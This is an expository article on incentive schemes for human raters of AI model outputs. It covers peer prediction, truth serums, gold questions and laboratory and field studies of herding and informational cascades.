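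Suppose the cutoff is 0.1. If raters could see only "high" or "low", they would do best to report honestly, because a rater's peer would see the same thing more often than not: about 64% of the time when the rater sees "high" and 69% when the rater sees "low".

A rater whose impression is 0.11 is just above the cutoff. Part of that impression is probably error, so her best guess of a peer's impression is only half as large, 0.055. This is below the cutoff, and the chance that a peer is above it is about 48%, so she does slightly better by answering "low". The 64% was an average over everyone above the cutoff, including people with no doubt at all, so it doesn't reflect the odds for raters whose choice was close.

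Once the raters nearest the cutoff switch, the cutoff rises, perhaps to 0.13. Raters just above 0.13 are then in the same position, so the cutoff rises again. Frongillo and colleagues show that in this example it keeps rising until everyone answers "low" to everything. A cutoff that starts below 0 falls until everyone answers "high". Only a cutoff of exactly 0 stays where it is, and any error in setting it starts the drift.

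They assume that only a few raters adjust at a time. The process is easier to follow if all raters move at once to the most profitable cutoff. In this example, that cutoff is always double the current one, because a rater expects a peer's impression to be half her own.

| Round | Cutoff | Share of impressions above it |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.1 | 47% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 44% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 39% |
| 3 | 0.8 | 29% |
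| 4 | 1.6 | 13% |
| 5 | 3.2 | 1% |

Agreement between two raters rises from about 67% at the start to about 98% after the fifth round. A manager who watched only the agreement scores would think the raters were getting better.

Frongillo and colleagues derived this result mathematically and did not observe any raters. In their model, raters know how impressions are distributed and where their peers' cutoff lies, and they care only about pay. The gain from switching is tiny near the cutoff, so a modest preference for honesty would stop the drift early. Gold questions would also slow it if the company chose some close to the cutoff.

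Whether a cutoff holds also depends on how the responses are distributed, and it can hold for some distributions with several peaks. Suppose most responses are either plainly harmful or plainly harmless. A rater whose impression falls just on the harmful side of the gap can infer that the response probably belongs to the harmful group and that her peers' impressions are probably more severe than hers, so she has no reason to switch. Drift is a greater risk for qualities that vary smoothly, such as politeness or essay quality, because many cases lie close to any line the company might draw.

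## Crowd workers paid by comparison with their peers

Frongillo and colleagues worked out their drifting cutoffs without observing anyone. In two earlier experiments, separate teams of researchers hired crowd workers, people who do small online jobs, through Amazon Mechanical Turk and paid them by comparison with their peers. The workers' answers became more accurate in the first experiment, but in the second many workers stopped reporting what they had seen.

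### Questions about a website

In *Designing incentives for inexpert human raters*, Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) gave 2,055 workers five questions about a website and tested 14 incentive schemes on them. The researchers had an answer key, so they could tell whether a scheme made workers more accurate or only made them agree more with each other.

Workers in the comparison group got 2.08 of the five questions right on average. Penalizing workers who disagreed with the majority raised this to 2.54. Asking workers to predict other people's answers as well as give their own, and promising that truthful answers would pay, raised it to 2.55. Neither rewarding workers for agreeing with others nor rewarding them for being right had a significant effect.

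The gains are respectable, at a little over 20%, although workers in the best groups still got about half the questions wrong. Oddly, only the penalty for disagreeing had a clear effect, even though a bonus for agreeing can come to exactly the same pay. Perhaps workers care more about losing money than about gaining it. But each scheme had only about 150 workers on average, so one scheme could reach statistical significance and a nearly identical one miss it by chance. The safest reading is that the penalty did no harm here and probably helped.

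### Trick or treat

Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014), in *Trick or Treat*, removed the work of finding the answer. They told workers a story about children on Halloween. The children visit a house of type A or type B, with equal chances, and don't know which. Each child secretly gets one candy:

| | M&M's | Gummy bears |
|---|---|---|
| **House A** | 20% | 80% |
| **House B** | 70% | 30% |

A clown then asks each child which candy they got and pays them based on their own report and the other children's reports. Getting M&M's is some evidence that this is house B, so a child who got them expects a 59% chance that another child did too. For a child who got gummy bears, the chance that another child also got them is 66%. Overall, two honest children give the same report 63% of the time.

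The researchers used several payment rules. In the first two, the clown compared each player with one other player, chosen at random:

| The player reports | The other reports | Rule 1 pays | Rule 2 pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| M&M's | M&M's | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| M&M's | Gummy bears | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Gummy bears | M&M's | $0.30 | $0.10 |
| Gummy bears | Gummy bears | $1.20 | $1.50 |

Under rule 2, if everyone is honest, a player earns on average

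$$0.63 \times \$1.50 + 0.37 \times \$0.10 \approx \$0.98$$

No single player can do better by lying if the others are honest. A player with gummy bears expects about $1.03 for reporting them and $0.57 for claiming M&M's, while a player with M&M's expects $0.92 for telling the truth and $0.68 for lying. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, as the theory behind the rule requires. But if all the players report the same candy every time, whatever they got, each earns $1.50. Under rule 1, honest players earn about $0.91, and players earn the most when everyone reports M&M's.

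Each game under these rules had three players, who stayed together for 20 rounds and saw each other's reports after every round. Each player received a dollar for taking part, plus their average payment per round.

Under rule 1, the share of games in which everyone reported M&M's rose from 8% at the start to about 46% at the end. The researchers had hoped that rule 2 would make it harder to settle on one candy, since both paid the same. More players started out honest (32%, compared with 16% under rule 1), but 36% of the games still ended with everyone reporting gummy bears. In the exit survey, players said they had settled on gummy bears once they realized that this candy was slightly more common (55% of all candies). Under either rule, at most about one game in twenty ended with all players honest.

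Gao and colleagues then tried to discourage these patterns by putting players in groups of four and basing each player's pay on the other three players' reports. Under rule 3, players who all gave the same report earned $0.80 each, but any one of them could earn $0.90 by switching, so uniform reports were no longer stable. Under rule 4, uniform reports earned only $0.15, while honest reporting earned about $0.50.

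Both rules deterred uniform answers, and fewer than 2% of games under rule 4 ended on one. But no game under either rule ended with everyone reporting honestly. More than half the players under rule 3 reported almost at random, perhaps because they didn't understand the payment table. About a quarter of those under rule 4 had switched to always reporting M&M's by the end.

A final group earned $0.90 a round whatever they reported. Two thirds of them told the truth in every round, compared with 20% under rule 3 and 16% under rule 4.

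This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pay, because the flat-pay workers also played alone and never saw anyone else's reports. Their games make up nearly half of the 861 in the experiment. A flat-pay group that could see its partners' reports would have separated the two effects. The instructions also told players that they were free to claim either candy, because crowd workers tend to fear that a false answer will get their work rejected. Employers normally tell raters not to give false answers, so raters who see a false report as cheating may be less willing to make one than these players were.

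### Why the two results differ

The biggest difference is probably effort. Players in the candy game knew the truth without having to work for it, so a payment rule could only make them less honest. The website workers had to read before they could answer, which tempted them to answer carelessly, and the prospect of being compared with others gave them a reason to read. Gao and colleagues suspected this too, and suggested that such rules may suit tasks in which telling the truth takes much more effort than gaming the payments.

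The candy players also had 20 rounds to learn one another's habits and a payment table in front of them throughout. The website workers did a single task, could not watch their peers settle on an answer, and had no table showing how well a uniform answer would pay. Lehmann (2025), in a review of this research titled *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, similarly criticizes the candy game because telling the truth took no effort and the design made it very easy to learn how to beat the rule.

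Since the experiments differ in all these ways, they can't show how much each difference matters. Two later experiments that Lehmann describes support the explanation based on effort. Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025) asked people which of two boxes of marbles was the "true" one. Before answering, people could do extra, unpaid tasks, each of which let them see a marble drawn from the true box. One group earned a flat fee, another won or lost money on bets about how their peers would answer, and a third bet on the actual box. The people who bet on their peers did more of the extra tasks than those on a flat fee, but fewer than those who bet on the actual box. People who saw more marbles gave better answers. The researchers had explained the payments in full, without suggesting that honesty was the best strategy.

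In the other experiment, Karger and colleagues (2021) gave 1,284 people ten forecasting tasks and told some of them that they would earn the most by predicting the forecasts of "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record. These participants were about as accurate as those paid for being right, spent as much time on the questions and consulted as many sources. Lehmann points out that they may have considered the superforecasters a better guide to the truth than their own opinion. If so, trying to match them was nearly the same as trying to be right. Raters are in a similar position when they have to match a careful specialist, but not when they have to match hurried colleagues.

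Rating model outputs resembles both experiments. Reading two long answers takes effort, as the website task did. But raters may judge thousands of pairs under the same payment scheme, so they have at least as much time to learn what pays as the candy players did.

### Paying raters for what their answers predict

Economists and computer scientists have been trying since the early 2000s to design payments that still encourage raters to examine each item without also encouraging them to guess what others will say. Most of their rules belong to a family called peer prediction, which scores a rater's report against other people's reports and is designed so that a rater earns the most by reporting honestly if the others do too.

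The original version of peer prediction comes from *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005). The company turns each rater's report into a forecast of what a peer will report, and pays the rater according to the forecast's accuracy. In the last section's example of rare harm, a rater who saw harm expected only 39% of peers to see it too, so a bonus for matching gave her a reason to answer "fine". With peer prediction, if she answers "harmful", the company forecasts a 39% chance that a peer will report harm. If she answers "fine", it forecasts 6%, which is what a rater who saw nothing wrong would expect. Suppose she earns a dollar minus the squared error of the forecast. Having seen harm, she expects about 76 cents for answering "harmful" and 66 cents for answering "fine", so she expects to earn more by telling the truth even though she thinks most peers will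 disagree.

Raters can still earn more by all giving the same answer than by being honest. If they all answer "fine" to everything, the 6% forecast is almost perfect and each earns more than 99 cents, compared with an average of about 92 cents if all are honest. Players in the candy game, which used a later rule of the same type, found the better-paid pattern within a few minutes. The company also has to know the 39% and 6% figures in advance, which requires knowing a good deal about how often harm occurs and how often raters notice it.

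Prelec (2004) removed this last requirement in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*. The truth serum asks each person two questions: what is your answer, and what share of people will give each answer? A person who gives answer $k$ scores

$$\ln\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k} + \alpha\sum_j \bar{x}_j \ln\frac{y_j}{\bar{x}_j}$$

Here $\bar{x}_k$ is the share of people who gave answer $k$, and $\bar{y}_k$ is the geometric average of the shares that people predicted for it. The first term is positive if the answer is more common than people predicted. The second term, with a positive weight $\alpha$, rewards accurate predictions. It compares the person's prediction $y_j$ for each answer $j$ with the actual share, and reaches its maximum, zero, when the two match.

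The first term works because people treat their own experience as evidence about others. Suppose a very large group of honest children visits house B. Seventy percent of them get M&M's and predict that 59% of the group did. The rest predict 34%, which makes the geometric average of all the predictions about 50%. M&M's are therefore "surprisingly common" and score ln(0.70/0.50), or about 0.34, while gummy bears score about −0.46. At house A, the signs are reversed. A child with M&M's doesn't know which house it is, but B is more likely, so she expects an average score of 0.12 if she tells the truth and −0.29 if she lies. For the same reason, people who honestly report a minority view can score well, for example when 30% of people hold the view but the predicted share was 20%.

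The serum doesn't rule out uniform answers either. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which applies the serum to training AI models, points out that everyone's scores add up to zero when $\alpha$ is 1. Agreeing on a single answer then leaves the group's total score unchanged and saves raters the effort of thinking.

Hardly anyone could work out these scores while answering a survey, so Prelec suggested leaving the formula unexplained and assuring people that truthful answers would earn them the most. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and shows that most tests of the serum actually test the assurance. The assurance often works. Weaver and Prelec (2013) asked people how much of their earnings they would donate to charity. People gave 44% when the donations were real but claimed they would give 77% when they were hypothetical. Others who also answered hypothetically,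 but had been told that truthful answers paid best, said 47%. Other researchers found smaller effects or none.

These results don't show that the formula makes people honest, since people who believed the same assurance would presumably have behaved the same way under any formula. The assurance is also not strictly true, because honesty pays best only if other people are honest and the theory's assumptions hold. Lehmann puts the prediction group in the website experiment in this category too. Those workers improved after being told that truth paid and being asked to think about other people's answers, and either could have caused the improvement. Lehmann found one experiment, also by Weaver and Prelec, that left out the assurance and let people see only their scores. Participants claimed to recognize fewer made-up names as the survey went on, which is modest evidence that people can learn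 honesty from their scores without the assurance.

### Subtracting the agreement that comes free

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, dealt with uniform answers more directly, for raters who each judge several items. Their rule pays a rater for agreeing with a peer on an item, and then subtracts the agreement one would expect from the pair's general habits:

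$$R = A - \big[h_1 h_2 + (1-h_1)(1-h_2)\big]$$

$A$ is 1 if the two raters agree on the item and 0 if they don't. $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the shares of items that the first and second rater marked as, say, "harmful". The company calculates these shares from items that the two raters do not have in common. If one rater marked three of five such items as harmful and the other marked two of five, the expected agreement is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. Agreeing on the shared item then earns each rater 0.52, and disagreeing costs each of them 0.48.

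Cohen's kappa uses the same subtraction, so Dasgupta and Ghosh in effect turned a statistic for checking raters into a way of paying them.

In the candy game, honest players agree 63% of the time. They report M&M's 45% of the time and gummy bears 55%, so their expected agreement is 0.45² + 0.55² = 0.505, and this rule would give them a score of 0.63 − 0.505 = 0.125. Players who always report M&M's, as players came to do in nearly half the games under rule 1, agree every time, but their expected agreement is also 1, so they would score 0. Players who toss coins would also score 0 on average. Gao and colleagues did not test this rule, so we don't know whether real players would have told the truth or answered at random, as many did under rule 3.

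Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful, honest work is an equilibrium under their rule and that no other equilibrium pays more. It is essentially the only equilibrium if there is even a small chance that a rater's peer on each item is someone who reports honestly and is right more than half the time. The payments still have to be large enough to cover the effort. If a score of 1 is worth 40 cents, the honest candy players' score of 0.125 is worth 5 cents, and a rater who would need more than 5 cents to make looking worth the effort would do better to toss a coin.

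This is a practical problem because honest raters often disagree. If "good" and "bad" items are equally common, raters who are right 90% of the time score 0.32 on average, compared with only 0.08 for raters who are right 70% of the time. Shnayder and Parkes (2016), in *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, simulated several rules on three million grades that students in online courses had given one another. Under every rule, the students would have gained relatively little by making an effort, because their peers disagreed so often.

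The proof also assumes that a rater who makes no effort learns nothing about the item, so careless reports are no better than coin tosses. But raters can see at a glance which of two outputs is longer. If they all choose the longer one, as in the earlier example that gave a kappa of 1, they score 0.5 per item, four times what they would score for honest reports in the candy game. So although the rule removes the reward for giving every item the same answer, it can still reward raters for following the same superficial cue.

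### Paying for comparisons

Training data for reward models consist mostly of comparisons, which do not fit Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule well. The rule treats items as interchangeable, but a rater who prefers output A to B and B to C will probably prefer A to C, so the answers depend on one another. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) bases payment on this dependence.

Suppose a rater compares outputs A and B. The company finds one peer who compared a third output, C, with B, and another who compared C with A. Write each report as 1 if the rater chose the first output named and −1 if they chose the second. The rater's payment is

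$$s_{AB}\,s_{CB} - s_{AB}\,s_{CA}$$

where $s_{AB}$ is the rater's own report and the other two are the peers'. The rater gets a bonus for agreeing with the first peer and a penalty for agreeing with the second, hence the paper's title. If the rater chose A, the possible payments are:

| First peer, comparing C and B | Second peer, comparing C and A | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses C | Chooses A | 2 |
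| Chooses C | Chooses C | 0 |
| Chooses B | Chooses A | 0 |
| Chooses B | Chooses C | −2 |

In the top row, the peers rank A above C and C above B, which fits the rater's choice of A over B. In the bottom row, they imply the reverse. A rater who prefers A has some evidence that A is good and B is poor, so they expect the top row more often than the bottom one. Raters who all choose whichever output comes first earn nothing, because the bonus and the penalty cancel. Adding a constant to the formula avoids negative pay without changing the incentives.

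Chen and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium in which all raters use the same strategy pays more, though reversing every answer pays the same. They assume that raters are similar enough for one person's taste to be evidence of another's. They also assume that if people tend to prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C by a wider margin than either. They acknowledge that the similarity assumption can fail when opinion is polarized. For example, a person who loves new gadgets may earn more by misreporting if their pay depends on two peers who want cheap, reliable phones.

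The rule was tested on the answers of 249 people who had ranked ten kinds of sushi for an older study. Over 75% of them would have earned a positive amount, compared with about half if everybody had answered at random. A related rule pays people for agreeing with their friends more than with strangers. In a similar test on 1,892 users of the music site Last.fm, more than 76% would have earned a positive amount for truthfully reporting whether they listened to Lady Gaga.

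These tests show that real tastes are regular enough for the formula to work. But nobody in them earned anything or had a reason to lie, and the researchers compared honesty only with random answers. A rater who wanted to game the rule might instead report the order she expected everyone else to give. If all raters rank by length, for example, their reports form a perfectly consistent ranking, and they earn an average of about 0.67 per comparison. Honest raters who share a view of quality but get each comparison wrong 20% of the time earn about 0.24.

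All the guarantees so far concern a rater's average payment. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, point out that such guarantees are too weak when pay isn't proportional to the score. In *Effort-aware Fairness* (2025), for instance, people competed for a $5 "Honesty bonus" that went to the top 10% of truth-serum scores. Suppose an honest answer always scores 5, while a strange answer scores 12 one time in four and 0 otherwise. The honest answer has the higher average, but only the strange one can win a prize that requires a score of 10. Zhang and colleagues found that no existing rule avoided this problem without strong assumptions, and proposed a rule that does so for questions with two answers. Under their rule, honesty gives a rater at least as good a chance of reaching any given score as any other strategy.

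Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) return to simple matching in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*. They ask raters to rank several outputs and pay each rater for every pair that a randomly chosen peer put in the same order. Four outputs, for example, give six pairs to compare. They prove that a rater does best by ranking honestly when peers do the same, even if the rater dislikes risk or is competing for a prize.

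This result rests on different assumptions from the last section's finding about matching, which it seems to contradict. In their model, nobody has any reason beforehand to expect one output to beat another, and each rater's impression is more likely to put a pair in the true order than in the wrong one. A rater's own preference is then always the best guess of a peer's preference. This rules out the case that causes trouble, where a rater prefers the second output but expects most colleagues to choose the first. *Carrot and Stick* excludes that case in much the same way. These rules are therefore most convincing when raters disagree because of honest mistakes, and least convincing when a rater knows that her taste is unusual.

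The 2026 paper also proves that raters earn more as a group when they all report honestly than when they all follow some other strategy, but only if they cannot coordinate on an outside ordering of the outputs, such as by length.

### How well these rules have done in practice

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 payment rules of this general kind and found the evidence for them limited and generally weak, so the review does not yet recommend using them in science, policy or business. One reason is that most of the rules are so complicated that researchers can barely explain them to participants. People who don't understand an incentive can respond to it only by trusting whoever tells them that honest answers earn more.

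The positive results are mostly small. A variant called the peer truth serum slightly improved the grades that students gave one another in a real class and the answers that paid online workers gave about themselves. In a second study by Baillon and colleagues, 10% more people admitted breaking safety guidance on infectious disease when they bet on their peers, which suggests that betting helped them overcome embarrassment. But it also lowered participants' ratings of how well they had understood the task. A very similar scheme, the Bayesian market, made no difference to honesty in another experiment.

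Research since the review has added more theory than field evidence. Chen and colleagues tested their 2026 rule on simulated rankings and on the same sushi data, and *Effort-aware Fairness* used the truth serum without testing it. Other researchers have scored AI models against one another, as in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026). An experiment would settle the matter for raters if it paid some of them by one of these rules and the rest a flat rate to judge real pairs of model outputs, and had some way of knowing what they privately thought.

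### Checking raters against known answers

Lehmann advises against all these rules when the correct answers are available, because a rater who will be compared with the correct answer has no reason to guess what colleagues will say. A company can do this for a small part of the work by basing a bonus on gold questions, whose answers it already knows. As long as raters can't tell which items these are, they have a reason to answer all of them carefully.

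When raters compare model outputs, the difficulty is finding items with known answers. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, suggest using the pairs about which an existing reward model is most certain. They checked one such model against six collections of human preferences. In most collections, the model agreed with the human label more than 90% of the time on the tenth of pairs where it was most certain.

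They then hired 90 people on Prolific, another site for online workers, and compared these gold questions with a common alternative, items that openly tell raters to "select the first option" to show they are paying attention. For each type, they compared how accurately raters who passed every check and raters who missed at least one answered the ordinary items. The gap was larger with the gold questions. Raters can easily spot an explicit instruction, so passing that kind of check is little evidence of how they treat the other items.

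The experiment shows that gold questions are better at identifying careful raters, but it doesn't show that a bonus tied to them makes raters more careful. According to the theory in the same paper, when a bonus depends on passing a fixed mark and there are many gold questions, a rater comfortably above the mark can put in a little less effort with almost no risk of losing the bonus. Raters will therefore tend to let their scores fall toward the mark, so the company has to set it carefully.

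Gold questions also help least on close calls, where raters are most tempted to guess what others will say. When the answer to a pair is certain, a rater's own judgment probably matches both her colleagues' answers and the company's. She could get all of these pairs right and still report the response she expects others to prefer on every close call. And if a reward model chose the gold questions, a rater will lose money for disagreeing with it, even when she has a good reason.

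Checking raters against an expert on ordinary items has a different problem, which is that careful people often disagree (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *How Humans Help LLMs*). Suppose that on a typical pair 60% of people prefer the first output, and that both the rater and the expert are drawn from those people. Even if both take great care, they agree only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, compared with 50% for a rater who tosses a coin. On three of the four preference datasets Liu, Wang and colleagues studied, an expert would need to check roughly 100 to 500 items per rater to tell diligent raters from careless ones with reasonable confidence. They remark that a company that could afford this might as well hire the experts to do the rating.

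One proposal is to show raters some of the same pairs twice and pay them for consistency. A careful rater should usually give the same answer again, even if her taste is unusual. Suppose careful raters repeat their answers 95% of the time. A rater who tosses a coin on a fifth of the items will repeat hers only 86% of the time. That gap is much easier to detect than one between 52% and 50%.

Unlike the other schemes, this approach doesn't base a rater's payment on anyone else's answer, so a rater with a minority view loses nothing by reporting it. But it can't detect a rater who is consistent for the wrong reason. Someone who always picks the longer output, or the one she thinks her colleagues would pick, will give the same answer twice and collect the full bonus.

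## Herding experiments: what happens when people see earlier answers

A rater who can see earlier answers can follow them instead of guessing what others will say. This herding can be sensible for each rater and still lead the whole group to a wrong answer.

### How a crowd settles on a wrong answer

The economist Banerjee (1992) showed in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* that people who decide one after another may copy others instead of using their own information, and that the outcome is inefficient. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, gave the pattern its usual name, an informational cascade, which begins when a person's choice no longer depends on her private information.

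Suppose one of two outputs, A and B, is better, and raters start with no reason to favor either. They judge in turn, and each sees all the earlier choices. Each rater's own impression is right two times in three. A rater whose evidence is evenly split goes with her own impression.

The first rater reports her impression. The second does too, because even if her impression conflicts with the first rater's choice, the two only cancel out. Suppose both choose A, but the third rater's impression favors B. She can infer that both earlier raters had impressions favoring A. One of these cancels her own, and the other leaves A with a two-in-three chance of being better, so she should choose A if she wants to be right.

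The third rater would have chosen A whatever her own impression, so the fourth learns nothing from her choice. The fourth is therefore in the same position as the third, and so is every later rater. A hundred raters may choose A based on only two raters' impressions.

| First two impressions | Chance | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 4/9 | Everyone else chooses the better output |
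| Both wrong | 1/9 | Everyone else chooses the worse output |
| One right, one wrong | 4/9 | The third rater starts afresh |

A wrong cascade is a quarter as likely as a right one, so the crowd locks onto the wrong answer one time in five. In general, if each impression is right with probability $p$, the chance of ending up in a wrong cascade is

$$\frac{(1-p)^2}{p^2 + (1-p)^2}$$

The eleven raters in the earlier example are each right 70% of the time. If they judge separately, the chance that the majority is correct is about 92%, but if they judge in turn and see earlier choices, it falls to about 84%. Hiring more raters would make the majority more reliable if they judged separately, but would hardly help if they could see earlier choices.

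Bikhchandani and colleagues assume that a person with evenly split evidence tosses a coin. The second rater therefore sometimes follows the first against her own impression, which makes her choice weaker evidence of what she saw. If impressions are right two times in three, the chance of a wrong cascade is two in seven, compared with one in five if evenly split raters follow their own impressions. An endless line of raters therefore does only slightly better than the first rater alone, who is wrong one time in three.

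Cascades are also fragile, because everyone can work out how little evidence they rest on. Suppose a hundred raters have chosen A, and then a specialist, whom everyone knows to be right 90% of the time, thinks B is better. The hundred choices provide only as much evidence as two impressions, so the odds are 4 to 1 in favor of A. The specialist's impression favors B by 9 to 1, which makes the combined odds 9 to 4 in favor of B. She should choose B, and the next ordinary rater should follow her even if his own impression favors A.

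The problem would largely disappear if raters could see what earlier raters had noticed as well as what they chose. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that even people who followed the crowd would then add to the shared evidence. Enough contrary impressions would eventually correct a mistake.

### Cascades in the laboratory

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the theory in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). They used two urns. One held two balls marked "a" and one marked "b", and the other held one marked "a" and two marked "b". The experimenters picked an urn at random, and six students took turns to draw a ball in private, put it back and publicly guess which urn it came from. As in the example above, each ball drawn pointed to the right urn two times in three. A correct guess earned $2.

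In 56 rounds with these urns, the early guesses leaned far enough to one side to make a cascade possible. A cascade formed in 41 of those rounds (73%), and in some of them people settled on the wrong urn.

People can make a run of identical guesses without reasoning as the theory describes, because someone who trusts only her own ball will still match the earlier guesses whenever her ball agrees with them. The informative cases are those in which a person's ball contradicts the earlier guesses. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, tested whether people combined the evidence correctly and found little sign that they did. The rule "follow your own signal" explained participants' choices much better.

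Drehmann, Oechssler and Roider (2005), in *Herding with and without Payoff Externalities*, reached a similar conclusion with more than 6,000 people, including 267 management consultants. Participants chose between two investments after seeing a private tip and the choices of earlier people in their group, which usually had 20 members. They followed the theory less often than participants in 12 earlier experiments. The researchers attributed this to the longer sequences and to one investment being slightly more likely to succeed from the start. The consultants were somewhat more likely than the others to follow their own tip.

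People who rely too much on their own impressions make more mistakes, but their choices still give information to those who answer later. A crowd of such people is therefore more likely to recover from a wrong answer than the theory predicts. For the same reason, a few stubborn raters may be worth having, even though they would lower a team's agreement score.

### One set of songs, eight different charts

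Unlike the urn experiments, many rating tasks have no right answer. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) studied matters of taste in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They built a website with 48 songs by little-known bands, where 14,341 visitors over two experiments could listen to songs, rate them and download the ones they liked.

A fifth of the visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers split the rest into eight "worlds" of about 700 people each, where visitors also saw how many times earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. All the counts started at zero.

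In all eight worlds, the popular songs were more popular, and the unpopular ones less popular, than among visitors who couldn't see the counts. Which songs were hits also varied more between worlds than between two random halves of the independent group. The songs that independent visitors liked best rarely did badly in the eight worlds, and the songs they liked least rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

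A company that shows raters one another's answers in effect sees only one of these worlds. It would find that the raters largely agreed, but it could not know that a second group just like the first would have agreed on something else.

Both effects were stronger in the second experiment, in which the site listed the songs in order of popularity instead of arranging them randomly in a grid. This put the popular songs at the top of the page, so position may explain part of the difference. Position and download counts can also affect which songs people hear. Visitors listened to fewer than four songs on average, and probably tended to pick ones that others had downloaded. A rater who has to judge a particular pair of outputs can't skip either one, so the effect on raters could be smaller.

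### A single vote on a comment

Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor came closer to measuring changes of opinion in an experiment on a news site similar to Reddit. For five months they gave randomly chosen comments an artificial initial up-vote or down-vote and left others alone. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that random assignment was essential because a comment with good early ratings may keep getting them simply because it is good.

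The experiment covered 101,281 comments. According to MIT News, the next person to see a comment with an artificial up-vote was 32% more likely to up-vote it too. This increase is relative, so if 50 in 1,000 viewers would normally up-vote a comment, 66 would do so after the artificial vote. The effect persisted, and these comments ended up with ratings 25% higher on average.

Down-votes, by contrast, attracted some further down-votes but also extra up-votes from people who seemed to be correcting an unfair score, and the two effects canceled out. Duncan Watts, one of the researchers behind the music experiment, told MIT News that this would be easier to explain if the site's users were generally inclined to be positive. If the same asymmetry holds for raters, visible early ratings would inflate scores overall and make them less reliable.

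At least part of the artificial votes' effect was a change of opinion. The votes made people more likely to vote, but they also changed the proportion of up-votes within groups of similar users. Taylor reports little evidence that the votes merely drew in people who were always going to vote a certain way.

Nobody paid these users for agreeing, so herding doesn't require a reward for matching other people's answers. Up-votes led to herding on comments about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on comments about economics, IT, general news or stories posted for fun. The researchers did not know why, which makes it hard to predict which rating tasks would be most prone to herding.

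### Estimates that converge without getting closer to the truth

In the third study, *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich six factual questions, such as how many murders the Swiss police had registered in 2006. The students worked in groups of 12 and gave five estimates for each question. They earned money only for estimates close to the truth, up to 1.40 Swiss francs each, so they had good reason to ignore any wish to conform.

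For two of the questions, the students saw none of each other's answers. For another two they saw the group's average after each round, and for the last two they saw every individual estimate. The questions and conditions rotated across groups, so the researchers could compare answers to the same question with and without this information.

The geometric mean of the independent crowd's guesses was 174, fairly close to the true number of murders, 198. A few enormous guesses pulled the ordinary average up to 838, but the geometric mean gives such guesses less weight.

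When students could see other answers, their estimates moved much closer together, but the group's collective estimate barely improved. Because the estimates were closer together, the truth also tended to lie nearer the edge of the group's range, where someone relying on the group would be less likely to look. The students still became more confident than students who had seen no other answers. If a company asks raters how sure they are, those who have seen one another's answers could therefore report more confidence without being much more accurate.

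### When seeing other answers helps

Although the groups barely improved, their members did. This follows from an identity that Lorenz and colleagues use to analyze their results:

$$\text{average individual error} = \text{collective error} + \text{diversity}$$

Each error is a squared distance from the truth, and diversity is the average squared distance from the group's mean. Suppose the right answer is 10, and two people say 6 and 16. Their mean is 11, so the collective error is 1, the diversity is 25 and the average individual error is 26. They then see each other's answers and change their own to 10 and 12. The mean and the collective error stay the same, but the average individual error falls to 2.

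If diversity falls and collective error stays the same, the typical person must have become more accurate. *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* measured this directly in groups of six estimating proportions. The median individual error fell from 11.9 on a 100-point scale to 10.0 after people saw each other's answers, and to 9.8 after another round.

Whether a company gains from showing raters earlier answers depends on how it uses the ratings. If it keeps only one rater's label for each item, as OpenAI did for most of its InstructGPT comparisons, seeing a colleague's answer may make that rater more accurate. If it combines several raters' answers, it already gets the benefit of averaging. Showing raters each other's answers then adds little, and the company can no longer tell how much they would have disagreed on their own.

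Social influence can improve even the collective estimate under the right conditions. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) used a mathematical model to reproduce the results of an earlier experiment and concluded that whether influence helps or harms depends on how diverse and how accurate the group is to begin with.

In the Zurich experiment, for example, most students' estimates were too low, while the averages they saw were usually too high because of a few enormous guesses. Moving toward the average therefore took many students closer to the truth, and the collective error fell slightly. If most students had started too high, moving toward the same average would have taken them further from the truth.

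Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, found a similar dependence when they reanalyzed four experiments with 2,885 participants in total. The effect of social influence depended on the combination of how the first estimates were spread and how far influence was concentrated in a few people. A prominent rater whom everyone follows can help a team if the other members mostly share the same mistake, but can harm it if their separate mistakes would have canceled out.

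How people respond to influence can also be informative, even if their influenced answers aren't relied on. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* proposes considering how much each person resists moving toward the others' answers. *Accuracy-Risk Trade-Off Due to Social Learning in Crowd-Sourced Financial Predictions* reviews earlier research in which selecting the more resistant people improved collective accuracy, presumably because people who know more have less reason to move. This method would also select stubborn people who know nothing, so it would help a company to check the resistant raters against some gold questions too.

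### Learning, fitting in and being paid to match

People follow visible answers for several reasons. *A normative theory of luck* distinguishes between people who think others know better and people who feel uncomfortable standing apart from the crowd. Raters who are rewarded for matching others have another reason to follow them, even if they are sure the others are wrong and don't mind disagreeing.

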